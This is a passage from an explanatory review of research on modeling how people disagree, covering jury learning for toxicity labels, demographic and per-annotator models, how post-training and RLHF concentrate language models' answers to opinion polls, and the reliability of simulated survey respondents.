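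Testing on new comments is demanding. Plepi and colleagues modeled Reddit users' verdicts on personal disputes. One of their models was 86.1 percent accurate when it had already seen other verdicts on the same disputes and 86.0 percent accurate for new annotators, but only 66.5 percent accurate on new disputes. It had apparently learned more about how people judged each dispute than about how each annotator tends to judge. None of their five models exceeded 70 percent on new disputes. About 71 percent of all the verdicts in the data were "not at fault", so always giving that answer would probably have been more accurate.

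Gordon and colleagues also tested whole juries by comparing the mean of the model's predictions for ten annotators with the mean of those annotators' actual ratings. Across 550 comments, the error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. They attribute the lower error to the model's information about who was on the panel. A panel of ten can differ a good deal from the public. If 70 percent of people rate a comment 0 and 30 percent rate it 4, even a classifier that predicted the public's mean exactly would miss the mean of ten random people by 0.45 on average. The result therefore shows that jury learning can predict a known panel, but not that it predicts the public's average opinion better than the ordinary classifier does.

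### The juries that moderators chose

To find out whom people would put on a jury, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to fill twelve seats for an imaginary social network. The moderators saw sample comments and could specify each juror's race, gender and politics. The researchers analyzed 16 of the juries, leaving out two whose moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

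An ordinary classifier's implicit jury is the people who labeled its training data. In this dataset, that jury was 74 percent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members, or about nine of the twelve seats, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten prioritized groups that the sample comments targeted.

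The ordinary classifier predicted the chosen jurors' ratings poorly, with an error of 1.05. Jury learning reduced this to 0.62. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the classifier's decisions for 13.6 percent of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about these comments 46.4 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent for the rest.

The 13.6 percent figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury. The classifier and the jury model differ in design as well as in whom they represent, so some decisions would probably change even if the jury matched the dataset's composition. Comparing the moderators' juries with a jury that matched the dataset would separate the two effects.

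The method does not ensure that developers choose jurors fairly. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group or fill the jury with racists. They recommend that organizations publish their juries' composition and let the public try other compositions.

### Consulting the people a comment targets

Developers can also choose a jury badly without meaning to. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that developers may not recognize whom a comment targets, or may pick jurors who share their own views. Their system automates the choice. One model identifies the groups a comment might harm, and another predicts how annotators from those groups would rate it.

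They used the same toxicity data. Their second model takes as input a short description of the annotator, such as a White woman aged 55 to 64 who is politically independent, instead of learning an embedding for each group. It also uses the person's answers to a survey about online life, including whether they consider toxic posts a problem. This information reduced the error for individual annotators from 0.88 to 0.69. For members of the targeted group, the error fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error for their average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59.

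The first model is less reliable. In a check of 100 comments, it identified exactly the right groups for 58 and at least some of them for 81, so it would select entirely the wrong people about one time in five. The error of 0.59 appears to exclude these mistakes, because the researchers scored predictions for whichever group the model had identified.

Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to decide when to ask people from the community, not as a substitute for asking them. A model given only an annotator's race, opinion of toxic posts and choice of social media was as accurate as one given the full demographic description, so their system can work with less personal information.

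### What demographics add to knowing the annotator

Demographic information may help a model for an unexpected reason. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's language model Llama 3 8B to predict individual labels from 2,614 annotators in five datasets covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. Each model read the text either alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identity number for the annotator, or both.

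When models predicted how familiar annotators would label new texts, demographics improved the predictions somewhat and annotator ID numbers improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID numbers made no substantial difference. For new annotators, neither kind of information helped noticeably.

If the model had learned how, for example, older women tend to judge politeness, demographics should have helped with new annotators too. The researchers suspected that it had instead learned to identify individual annotators by their combination of attributes. They compared annotators whose combination was unique in the test data with those whose combination was common. Demographics helped most with the unique combinations and did not consistently help with the common ones.

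For Fleisig and colleagues, identity numbers instead raised the error from 0.88 to 0.92. They suggest that a language model makes poor use of an arbitrary number. But Orlikowski and colleagues also put identity numbers into the text, and found that they helped. One possible reason for the difference is that Orlikowski and colleagues' annotators gave an average of 56 labels each, compared with about 20 in the toxicity data. Fleisig and colleagues also had no original identity numbers, so they assigned one to each distinct set of survey answers.

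Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, defend demographics. They argue that earlier studies failed because they used one attribute at a time, and that combinations of attributes explain more. Their model learns a representation of each annotator's full combination. During training, it moves two annotators' representations closer together when they give a text the same label and further apart when they disagree. These are its F1 scores for individual labels on two datasets:

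| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate head for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Combined demographics | 0.725 | 0.645 |

The separate heads had little training data, with an average of about ten labels per annotator for hate speech and seven for toxicity. About a third of the toxicity annotators in the test did not appear in training. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because labeling every text "hate" would score about 0.60 and labeling every text "toxic" about 0.62.

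These results are consistent with Orlikowski and colleagues' explanation. Almost all the hate speech annotators in the test also appeared in training, and a long list of attributes often identifies one person. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the combined representations only on new annotators, or compare them with a model that learns an embedding for each annotator's ID. The main comparison doesn't include such a model.

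### How strongly the model pulls people toward the group

Gordon and colleagues warn that a model of this kind can draw too heavily on other annotators' labels. When it has few labels from someone, it relies on labels from people who seem similar, which has much the same effect as shrinkage. Unusual views could disappear from the predictions, and the developer would wrongly believe that the jury represented them.

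Their evidence against this is that the errors are similar across groups. That shows the model doesn't treat Black annotators as if they were White, but not how well it predicts people who disagree with most of their own group. An average error of 0.61 could hide much larger errors for them. Comparing the errors for dissenting annotators with those for the majority would test this more directly.

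Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that models' predictions still miss much of the variation in ratings. They measured how well each model predicted the variance of the ratings for each comment. A model that reads only the text predicts no variance, so its error of 1.16 should equal the average real variance. The best model had an error of 0.78, so about two-thirds of the variance was either missing or predicted for the wrong comments. An annotator embedding, which their model lacked, could have recovered more.

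Orlikowski and colleagues found better results for annotators seen in training. They split the texts at the median level of disagreement and measured the error in the predicted ratings. Giving the model each annotator's ID number reduced the error, especially on the more contested texts. In four of the five datasets, models given these numbers did almost as well on the contested texts as on the others. A single model can evidently predict many annotators' ratings without erasing dissent, if it has enough labels from each person.

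Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) got mixed results from jury learning in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, where they rebuilt it with a newer language model and tested it on the toxicity data and four other datasets. Their own model sends each prediction to two or three of several smaller networks, so that different networks can specialize in different groups. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it was much worse than the others on toxicity when they compared errors on individual ratings by demographic group.

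The difference may come from how they divided the data, since only 40 percent of the toxicity annotators appeared in both training and test. Jury learning has no learned embeddings for annotators who weren't in its training data. When Xu and colleagues scored the predictions comment by comment, mostly by averaging them, their model and jury learning did about equally well on toxicity. Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so a jury's verdict may be accurate even when the system is wrong about which jurors dissent.

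### Whether group seats stereotype people

Letting any Black woman fill a given jury seat may seem to rest on the assumption that Black women think alike. Inferring an individual's views from a group's average is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* by adding layers for demographic groups to models that predict individual annotators' toxicity labels. The layers did not significantly improve the predictions, and the researchers concluded that people's labels depend on much more than demographics.

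Gordon and colleagues reply that jury learning models individuals rather than groups. Each seat goes to a real annotator with their own predicted rating, and the interface shows where that person falls among others in the group. It also reports how often a different draw of jurors would change the verdict. Error falls from 0.81 to 0.61 when the model is given the individual annotator's identity. This supports their reply, because a model that relied on stereotypes would gain nothing from that information.

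The reply is less convincing for the verdict, which is the median of 100 juries' mean ratings. That median will usually be close to the average of the groups' mean predicted ratings, weighted by each group's number of seats. If three-quarters of the conservatives in the dataset would accept a comment and a quarter would strongly object, the verdict reflects only the average of their ratings. Gordon and colleagues concede that the verdict can still encourage the ecological fallacy, so they want developers to look at the range of juries too. If an automated filter acts on the verdict alone, nobody sees that range.

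### Grouping annotators by how they label

Annotators can also be grouped without demographic information. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculated how often each pair of annotators agreed on the texts both had labeled, correcting for chance. They then used a clustering algorithm to sort annotators who agreed with each other into groups, usually three. Each group's majority vote became a label for a model to predict.

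Clustering annotators gives a model more labels to learn from than it would have for one person. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment dataset, one annotator labeled 7,982 texts and another only 676. Separate classifiers for each cluster had a higher F1 score than separate classifiers for each person on 11 of 15 datasets.

However, Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' predictions by majority vote and scored the results against the majority labels, so the scores don't show whether the method preserved dissent. The method removes dissent twice, first within each cluster and then between clusters. The final label can even go against most of the annotators. For example, the Pidgin dataset's eleven annotators formed clusters of five, three and three. If all five in the largest cluster and one person in each of the others chose "negative", that label would have seven of the eleven votes but would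 lose by two clusters to one.

If three annotators consistently object to comments that the others accept, they may form their own cluster and get their own prediction. A developer who kept the clusters' predictions separate could then see this disagreement, which the final vote hides. Gordon and colleagues suggest looking for such groups of annotators in datasets without demographic information, so that developers could give them seats on a jury.

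## Opinion polls put to language models: what post-training did to the spread of answers

Per-annotator models learn how people disagree from labels that identify who gave them, whereas general-purpose language models learn mostly from ordinary text, written by people who disagree about many things. To find out whether a model's answers reflect that disagreement, researchers have given models opinion poll questions and compared the results with people's answers. They found that models' answers were often less spread out after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But a model's poll answers are hard to interpret, and some of the early conclusions have not held up.

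### OpinionQA

The founding study is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). It introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. The questions cover subjects such as guns, privacy and automation, and each poll had thousands of respondents. Pew records respondents' demographic details, such as age, religion and income, so the researchers could calculate how each of 60 demographic groups answered.

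Nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs answered the questions. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict internet text. The others had post-training based on human feedback, such as example answers written by people.

The researchers took each model's answers from its token probabilities for the option letters. In one example, a prompt steers an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to answer as a Democrat when asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities are −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Raising e to each power and rescaling the results to add up to one gives 55 percent for "a great deal", 45 percent for "a fair amount" and almost nothing for the other two.

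To compare a model with the public, Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, counting neighboring options as one step apart:

score = 1 − distance / (number of options − 1)

Suppose the public's answers to the gun question were 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. If a model puts all its probability on "a great deal", matching the public means moving 30 percent of it by one step, 20 percent by two and 10 percent by three. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the score is 0.67.

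| Model's answers (percent) | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 55, 45, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The even split scores highest, although a model could produce it without using the question at all.

On average, each of the 60 groups resembled the public more closely than any model did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's newest model in the study, text-davinci-003, matched the public less closely than the base model davinci did.

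The reason seems to be that text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99 percent of the probability to a single option. To test whether that option was the most common answer in some group, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's answers by raising every share to the thousandth power and rescaling, which turns even a 51–49 split into practically 100–0. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99 percent. A researcher who looked only at each group's most common answer would conclude that the model represented Democrats very well.

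This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the OpenAI models differed in more than one respect and the companies hadn't fully disclosed how they trained their models. AI21's human-feedback model matched much the same demographic groups as the base models, so post-training doesn't always have the same effect.

### How training on preferences can sharpen a split

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common kind of post-training, can turn a 70–30 split into near-certainty even when it works as intended. People choose the better of two replies, and a separate reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before RLHF.

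The usual reward model assumes that

share preferring A to B = e^(A's reward) / (e^(A's reward) + e^(B's reward))

If 70 of 100 people prefer the reply "acceptable" to the reply "toxic", the odds are 7 to 3, and the gap between the two rewards is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Let q be the probability that the language model answers "acceptable", and suppose the reference model gives each answer 50 percent. With a penalty of weight b on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, training maximizes

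0.85q − b × [q ln(q/0.5) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.5)]

The slope is 0.85 − b ln(q/(1 − q)). It is zero when ln(q/(1 − q)) = 0.85/b, so the best odds of "acceptable" to "toxic" are (7/3)^(1/b).

| Penalty weight b | Best probability of "acceptable" |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% |
| 1 | 70.0% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

The reward model has learned the split correctly in every row. The rows differ in how heavily the language model is penalized for moving away from the reference model to get a slightly higher reward. Without a penalty, it would always give the majority's answer, even if only 51 percent of people preferred it. Fitting the reward model to five-person majority votes would inflate the gap, as it does for a classifier, and even b = 1 would then give 83.7 percent.

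The result also depends on where the model starts. In general,

final odds = reference model's odds × (7/3)^(1/b)

With b = 1, a reference model that answers "acceptable" 90 percent of the time ends at 95.5 percent, and one that gives that answer 10 percent of the time ends at 20.6 percent.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". If the reference model gives one reply nearly all the probability, the trained model does too, almost regardless of what people prefer, so that reply may be one that only a minority prefers. If the reference model answers "toxic" 99 percent of the time and 70 percent of people prefer "acceptable", RLHF with a penalty weight of b = 1 raises the probability of "acceptable" from 1 percent to only 2.3 percent. With a low penalty weight, the reward instead overrides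 the reference model and exaggerates the majority's share.

Xiao and colleagues tested how often reference models are this lopsided by having models write two replies to each prompt and comparing the replies' probabilities. One reply was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect length is a cause, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, a reply ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. Length matters less for polls, where every answer is a single letter.

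Their correction replaces the penalty with a bonus of −ln(probability of the reply), which is larger for less likely replies. The best odds are then 7 to 3, whatever the reference model's odds were. The bonus would encourage gibberish if it applied to all possible text, so they use it only for replies that are likely enough under the reference model and keep the usual penalty for the rest.

The correction brought the language model's relative preference between two replies closer to the reward model's. The divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But the models' output became less varied. Its entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT. Matching the reward model's odds between pairs of replies evidently doesn't guarantee more variety overall.

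The correction would also not remove the sharpening that a small b causes. When Xiao and colleagues set b below 1, they divide the rewards by b and treat the result as the preferences to match. At b = 0.1, the target for the 70–30 example would be 99.98 percent.

The derivation shows that RLHF can make a split more lopsided, but not that it did so in text-davinci-003. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, and developers often stop earlier. It also assumes that people choose between chatbot replies as they would answer a poll, but someone who approves of the president may still prefer a chatbot that doesn't take sides.

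### The letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubted that token probabilities measure opinions. They gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The questions are about facts, such as a person's sex, whether they have health insurance, and whether they gave birth in the past year.

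Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while nearly everyone asked about giving birth answers no. A base model's answers had roughly the same spread on both questions. The spread varied with the model's size but hardly at all with the question.

The researchers then asked each question with its options in many different orders. All 43 models tended to choose the option labeled "A", the smaller models most strongly. A model that gives "A" 90 percent probability whatever it stands for would appear to represent a population that is 90 percent men when "male" comes first and 90 percent women when "female" does. Averaged over both orders, its answer is an even split. A model that responds to the content and gives "no" 90 percent probability in either order would still average 90 percent for "no".

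After this averaging, the base models' answers were close to an even split on every question, whatever the model's size. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question but were still more even than the census answers. Post-training brought answers closer to the census only among models with more than 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 matched the census most closely, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

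Scores like OpinionQA's can be misleading, because a model that always splits its answers evenly will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose one group's answers split 30, 25, 25 and 20 percent, and another's split 70, 20, 5 and 5. The model scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.65 with the second, though it reflects neither group's opinions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the Pew polls too. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models best matched people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on low incomes, and that all models poorly represented widowed people and those aged 65 or over. Within their demographic categories, the groups that base models matched best have the most evenly divided answers, and the poorly represented groups have the least evenly divided ones.

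Santurkar and colleagues had checked their results by shuffling the answer options, and the scores changed little. Shuffling couldn't have revealed this problem, because the most divided groups look best represented whatever order the options are in.

### What survives the objection

Averaging over answer orders can also mislead. A model that always gives 99 percent to whichever answer is labeled "A" looks perfectly balanced on average. The even averages therefore don't contradict the finding that text-davinci-003 put almost everything on one option. Anyone who asks the question in one fixed order still gets almost no spread in the answers.

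The model's resemblance to liberals' most common answers is also hard to explain by a preference for a letter, unless those answers came first unusually often. Repeating the comparison with the options in many orders would show whether letter preference is the cause. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think the apparent shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy groups after post-training could also be an artifact.

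The census results strengthen the finding that models represent the public poorly, but the claims about which groups base models resemble do not hold up. It is also unsafe to treat a base model's wider spread as a record of human disagreement that post-training erased, since much of that spread may arise because the model's answers depend little on the question.

A later comparison is better controlled because it uses the pretrained (base) and post-trained versions of the same models. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets, most of which record how groups of people answered questions. They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the predicted and real shares are identical and grows as they move apart. These are the averages, along with the results for a set of polls from many countries:

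| | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all models and datasets | 0.083 | 0.228 |
| International polls, Gemma | 0.094 | 0.270 |
| International polls, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.274 |
| International polls, Llama | 0.108 | 0.163 |

The post-trained version was further from the target in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama, which improved on a task that involves random draws from an urn, although Sorensen and colleagues write that the post-trained version was further on every task. They attribute most of the difference to the post-trained models' concentrated answers.

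The objection about even splits also applies to these figures. If people split 70–30, a prediction of 50–50 has a divergence of 0.021, and a prediction of 100–0 has a divergence of 0.117. A pretrained model could score much better than a post-trained one just by predicting even splits. The results table has no even-split baseline to rule this out.

Another of their tests gives more direct evidence of overconfidence. The models received several of one person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll, and predicted that person's next answer. The pretrained and post-trained versions of Gemma chose the right option about equally often, 42.1 and 40.4 percent of the time. But the log loss was 1.50 for the pretrained version and 4.10 for the post-trained one, which is worse than the 2.30 that would result from spreading the probability evenly over ten options. Post-training barely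 changed which answer the model rated most likely, but made it far too confident.

### Which stage of post-training

Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested the open-source model OLMo-2-7B after pretraining and after each of its three post-training stages. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. The second is direct preference optimization, which trains the model on preferences between replies without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can confirm are correct, such as solutions to math problems.

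The researchers used OpinionQA's score, multiplied by 100. They either asked the model what percentage of people would choose each option, or asked it for a single answer five times and counted the results.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Stated percentages | Five separate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.7 | 79.4 |
| After preference optimization | 69.3 | 81.5 |
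| After verifiable rewards | 65.4 | 72.3 |

Both scores rose slightly during preference optimization. If the derivation for RLHF explained the decline, most of it should have come at that stage, because preference optimization has the same optimum. The stated percentages got much worse during supervised fine-tuning, and the separate answers got worse mainly at the end.

Results from one small model aren't enough to show which stage matters most. The researchers held back only a tenth of the questions for testing, or about four of the 38 they took from OpinionQA. On the World Values Survey, the accuracy score for the stated percentages rose from 84.5 to 86.6 during post-training.

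### Correcting the answers afterward

Someone who can't retrain a model can still adjust its answers. Kambhatla and colleagues did this with a regression fitted to questions where people's real answers are known. Suppose a model gives four options 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent, while the real shares are 25, 50, 10 and 15. That question gives four pairs of numbers for the fit, the first being 60 and 25. The fitted regression adjusts each share in the model's answers to new questions, and the researchers rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

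The study tested 15 models on three surveys, with and without telling the model which demographic group to imitate. The correction raised the score in 94.8 percent of combinations, by an average of 16.3 points. One to ten questions with known answers were often enough.

The correction helped most where the original method had lost the spread of answers. Among the largest models from five families, the score for counting five separate answers rose from 64.0 to 84.6 after correction, while the score for stated percentages rose only from 80.1 to 85.1. On OpinionQA, the score for Claude 3.5's stated percentages stayed at 91.7.

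Some of the gain may also come from corrections that ignore the model's answers. In the main results for the World Values Survey without demographic prompts, 9 of the 15 corrected scores are exactly 80.3, across four different models. The regression probably gave every option the same share regardless of the model's answer, which after rescaling is an even split. The lasso, one of the regression methods the researchers tried, can drop its input entirely. In those cases, the correction would have restored a spread of answers without any information about what people think.

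The correction also improved predictions for some groups and worsened them for others. On a global survey about science and health, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1, while the score for Australia and New Zealand fell from 85.6 to 82.6. The researchers used one regression for all groups, and it tended to lower the scores of groups that the models already predicted well. They suggest that a separate regression for each group would probably do better.

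### Training for the spread

Sorensen and colleagues instead changed the training, using data they collected from more than 40 sources in which many answers are possible, such as poll responses, ratings and random draws. Each training example describes the task and then lists answers in random order, often all from one person. The model learns to predict the answers by minimizing log loss.

Before the first answer, the model has only the description, so log loss pushes it to match the real share of each answer. As more of a person's answers appear, the model should shift its probabilities toward the way that person tends to answer. The researchers trained for only one pass through the data, because log loss encourages accurate probabilities as long as the model hasn't begun to memorize its examples.

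On the seven datasets, all held out from training, Spectrum Tuning reduced the average divergence to 0.069, from 0.083 for the pretrained models. It did better than the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. The improvement is small, but these divergences don't reflect another weakness of the pretrained models, which gave only about half of their probability to the answers on offer and the rest to other text. After Spectrum Tuning, the share given to those answers was over 90 percent, nearly as high as for ordinary post-trained models.

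When the researchers used the same method on a smaller set of tasks that mostly have one correct answer, the average divergence was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of their own data. This fits their suggestion that ordinary post-training narrows models' answers partly because so many of its tasks have a single right answer.

Starting from the post-trained models instead of the pretrained ones gave the same average divergence, 0.069, so ordinary post-training had not permanently destroyed these models' ability to represent a split in opinion.

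Spectrum-tuned models are less capable assistants than ordinary post-trained models. They did worse on general tests of ability, scoring about as well as pretrained models, and often ignored precise instructions such as "in five words". The researchers tested nothing larger than 14 billion parameters. They suggest that giving the best single reply and representing a range of replies may conflict so much that developers will need separate models for the two jobs.

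## Simulated survey respondents: 395 personas and two political questions

Researchers can describe a person in a prompt and ask a language model how that person would answer a poll. The description is called a persona, and a set of such answers is called a silicon sample. If silicon samples were reliable, a pollster could test a questionnaire in minutes without interviewing anyone. But people who fit the same description often disagree, and a reliable silicon sample would have to reproduce that disagreement.

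Li and colleagues trace the method to a 2023 study by Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 first-person backstories based on real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of American voters. The study reported encouraging matches for groups such as each party's supporters. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) warned that the average synthetic answer could resemble the ANES average, but the answers varied too little. Regressions relating people's characteristics to their opinions also gave different coefficients on synthetic data, some with the opposite sign.

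Li and colleagues examined much narrower groups and proposed an explanation for the missing variation.

### How often a subgroup agrees almost completely

The 6,475 respondents in the study's 2020 ANES data fell into 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion, such as Hispanic Catholic men with a graduate degree. The prompt for each combination described the model as a US voter with those attributes answering a survey in 2020.

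The first question offered four positions on abortion, from never permitting it to always allowing it as a personal choice, plus "other". The second offered four policies toward unauthorized immigrants, from deporting them all to letting them become citizens without penalties. GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answered both. The researchers used the probability each model gave to each option, so the results don't depend on sampling settings.

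They measured disagreement by the variation ratio, the share of a group that does not give the modal answer:

variation ratio = 1 − share giving the modal answer

A 70–30 split has a variation ratio of 0.30. The table shows how many of the 395 subgroups had a ratio below 0.05, meaning that more than 95 percent of the subgroup gave the same answer. It also shows accuracy, the chance that an answer drawn from the model's probabilities matches the answer of a randomly chosen member of the subgroup. Accuracy is averaged across subgroups using survey weights, so larger subgroups count for more.

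| Source of answers | Abortion: ratio below 0.05 | Abortion: accuracy | Immigration: ratio below 0.05 | Immigration: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each subgroup's real shares | 40% | 0.44 | 30% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0.49 | nearly all | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 0.47 | nearly all | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | 0.48 | nearly all | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 0.44 | fewer | 0.55 |
| Each subgroup's modal answer | all | 0.56 | all | 0.59 |

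On abortion, GPT-4's answers were nearly uniform in twice as many subgroups as the human respondents' answers were. On immigration, the three larger models gave nearly uniform answers for almost every subgroup.

The human figures of 40 and 30 percent are probably too high, because small subgroups can be unanimous by chance. Subgroups average only about 16 respondents, and many must be far smaller. The survey's 40 Hindus, for example, could be spread over as many as 60 combinations of sex, race and education. A subgroup of one always has a variation ratio of zero. If respondents' views on abortion followed the national split, two people would agree 33 percent of the time, and three would all agree 14 percent of the time. In any subgroup of 20 or fewer, a single dissenter keeps the ratio at 0.05 or higher.

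The survey's own figures also suggest that small subgroup samples understate how much people vary. On abortion, an answer drawn from a subgroup's real shares matches a random member's answer 70 percent of the time when every subgroup counts equally, but only 44 percent when large subgroups count for more. Li and colleagues report both numbers without discussing the effect of small samples. Larger human samples would probably widen the gap between GPT-4 and people. They might also show that Llama 70B, which appears to match the human figure exactly, varies too little as well.

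### Two explanations for the missing variation

Li and colleagues compare two hypotheses. The biased sample hypothesis is that models learn from text that overrepresents some opinions, because some people write more than others and some views spread further. The other, the accuracy-optimization hypothesis, is that training rewards a model for matching people's answers, and a model matches most often by always giving the modal answer.

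They favor the second explanation, partly because GPT-4's answers depend on how much detail the persona contains. If the prompt says only that the person is a man, GPT-4 puts most of its probability on one position on abortion. If it also gives his race, education and religion, GPT-4 gives different positions for different men. The model therefore does contain the less common opinions. This is good evidence that unrepresentative training text can't be the whole explanation, but it would also fit any other process that concentrates a model's answers.

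Their other evidence is that the smallest Llama model is often less accurate and tends to give more varied answers, as one would expect if variation reduces accuracy. The larger Llama models don't fit this pattern. On abortion, the 405B model gave nearly uniform answers for twice as many subgroups as the 70B model did, but was slightly less accurate. On immigration, all four models had the same weighted accuracy.

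The hypothesis also conflates maximizing accuracy with maximizing likelihood. Next-word training maximizes likelihood by minimizing log loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true shares, as with the 70–30 comments. This objective therefore doesn't push a model to turn a known split into near-certainty. The model could still learn the wrong shares, because the training text is not a random sample of Americans' opinions.

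The hypothesis applies to methods that pick the top option or reward a single matching answer. Li and colleagues used the models' probabilities, so picking the top option can't explain these results. Post-training is the more likely cause. All four models had been post-trained, and reinforcement learning from human feedback can make an uneven split between answers more extreme when the penalty for diverging from the original model is small. Comparing each model with its pretrained version on the same 395 personas would test this directly.

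Both hypotheses could be partly right. Li and colleagues note that biased text may determine which answer a model treats as most common, while optimization determines how strongly the model favors it.

### When the favored answer is not the modal one

A model that maximized accuracy would give each subgroup's modal answer and score 0.56 on abortion. GPT-4 scored 0.49, even though its answers were nearly identical within most subgroups, so it must often have repeated an answer that was not the modal one. If each such mistake lowered accuracy within the subgroup by 20 percentage points, the 7-point shortfall would mean that GPT-4 made this mistake for subgroups containing about a third of the population.

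That estimate is rough, and the 0.56 is somewhat high because a respondent who is alone in a subgroup always matches its modal answer. Using the most common answer among all respondents is simpler and avoids this problem. About half of them thought that abortion should always be a personal choice, so giving that answer for every persona would have been about as accurate as GPT-4. On immigration, 55 percent chose citizenship for people who meet certain requirements, and all four models had an accuracy of 0.55, the same as giving that answer for every persona. The personas apparently added little or nothing to accuracy on either question.

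A model can predict the modal answer of every subgroup correctly and still get the most common answer in the whole population wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 people are religious. Of these, 42 percent would allow abortion only in cases such as rape, and 38 percent would always allow it. Of the other 40 people, 10 percent would allow it only in such cases, and 70 percent would always allow it. Overall, 51 percent would always allow abortion and 29 percent would allow it only in such cases. A model that gives each group's modal answer predicts 40 percent for always and 60 percent for only in such cases.

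GPT-4 showed this reversal. When the prompt gave no persona, or up to three attributes, its main answer was that abortion should always be a personal choice. When the researchers added religion and combined all the subgroups, its main answer changed to making abortion legal only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, a position just 23 percent of respondents had chosen.

Li and colleagues call this a failure of structural consistency, meaning that the answers for small groups don't add up to the answer for the larger group that contains them. They present it as separate from the missing variation but closely connected to it. The example shows that giving modal answers is enough to cause it, because modal answers don't add up across groups the way real survey shares do.

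They also suggest using detailed personas to restore variation. To estimate men's views, a researcher would ask about many kinds of men and take a weighted average. This produces more varied answers, but it would also have made the wrong position on abortion the most common one in GPT-4's silicon sample.

### Predictions made before the survey

A model may have seen the results of a well-known survey during training. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by publicly registering their predictions for the Baltimore Area Survey before it began. The survey interviews a new sample of residents every year.

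Their personas were much more detailed than those in the ANES study. Each of the 1,271 prompts contained one 2025 respondent's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were not in the 2025 survey. Later, 1,161 residents answered the same questions.

The simulated answers still varied too little. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average variance was 0.06, compared with 0.10 for residents. GPT-4.1 predicted that 85 percent of people walked a few times a week, but only 16 percent gave that answer. It predicted that 75 percent would prefer to stay in their current home, but only 30 percent did. Every simulated respondent said they never cycled. However, answers to a few questions varied more in the simulation than in the survey, including how often people drove and whether they worried about being able to afford to stay in their neighborhood.

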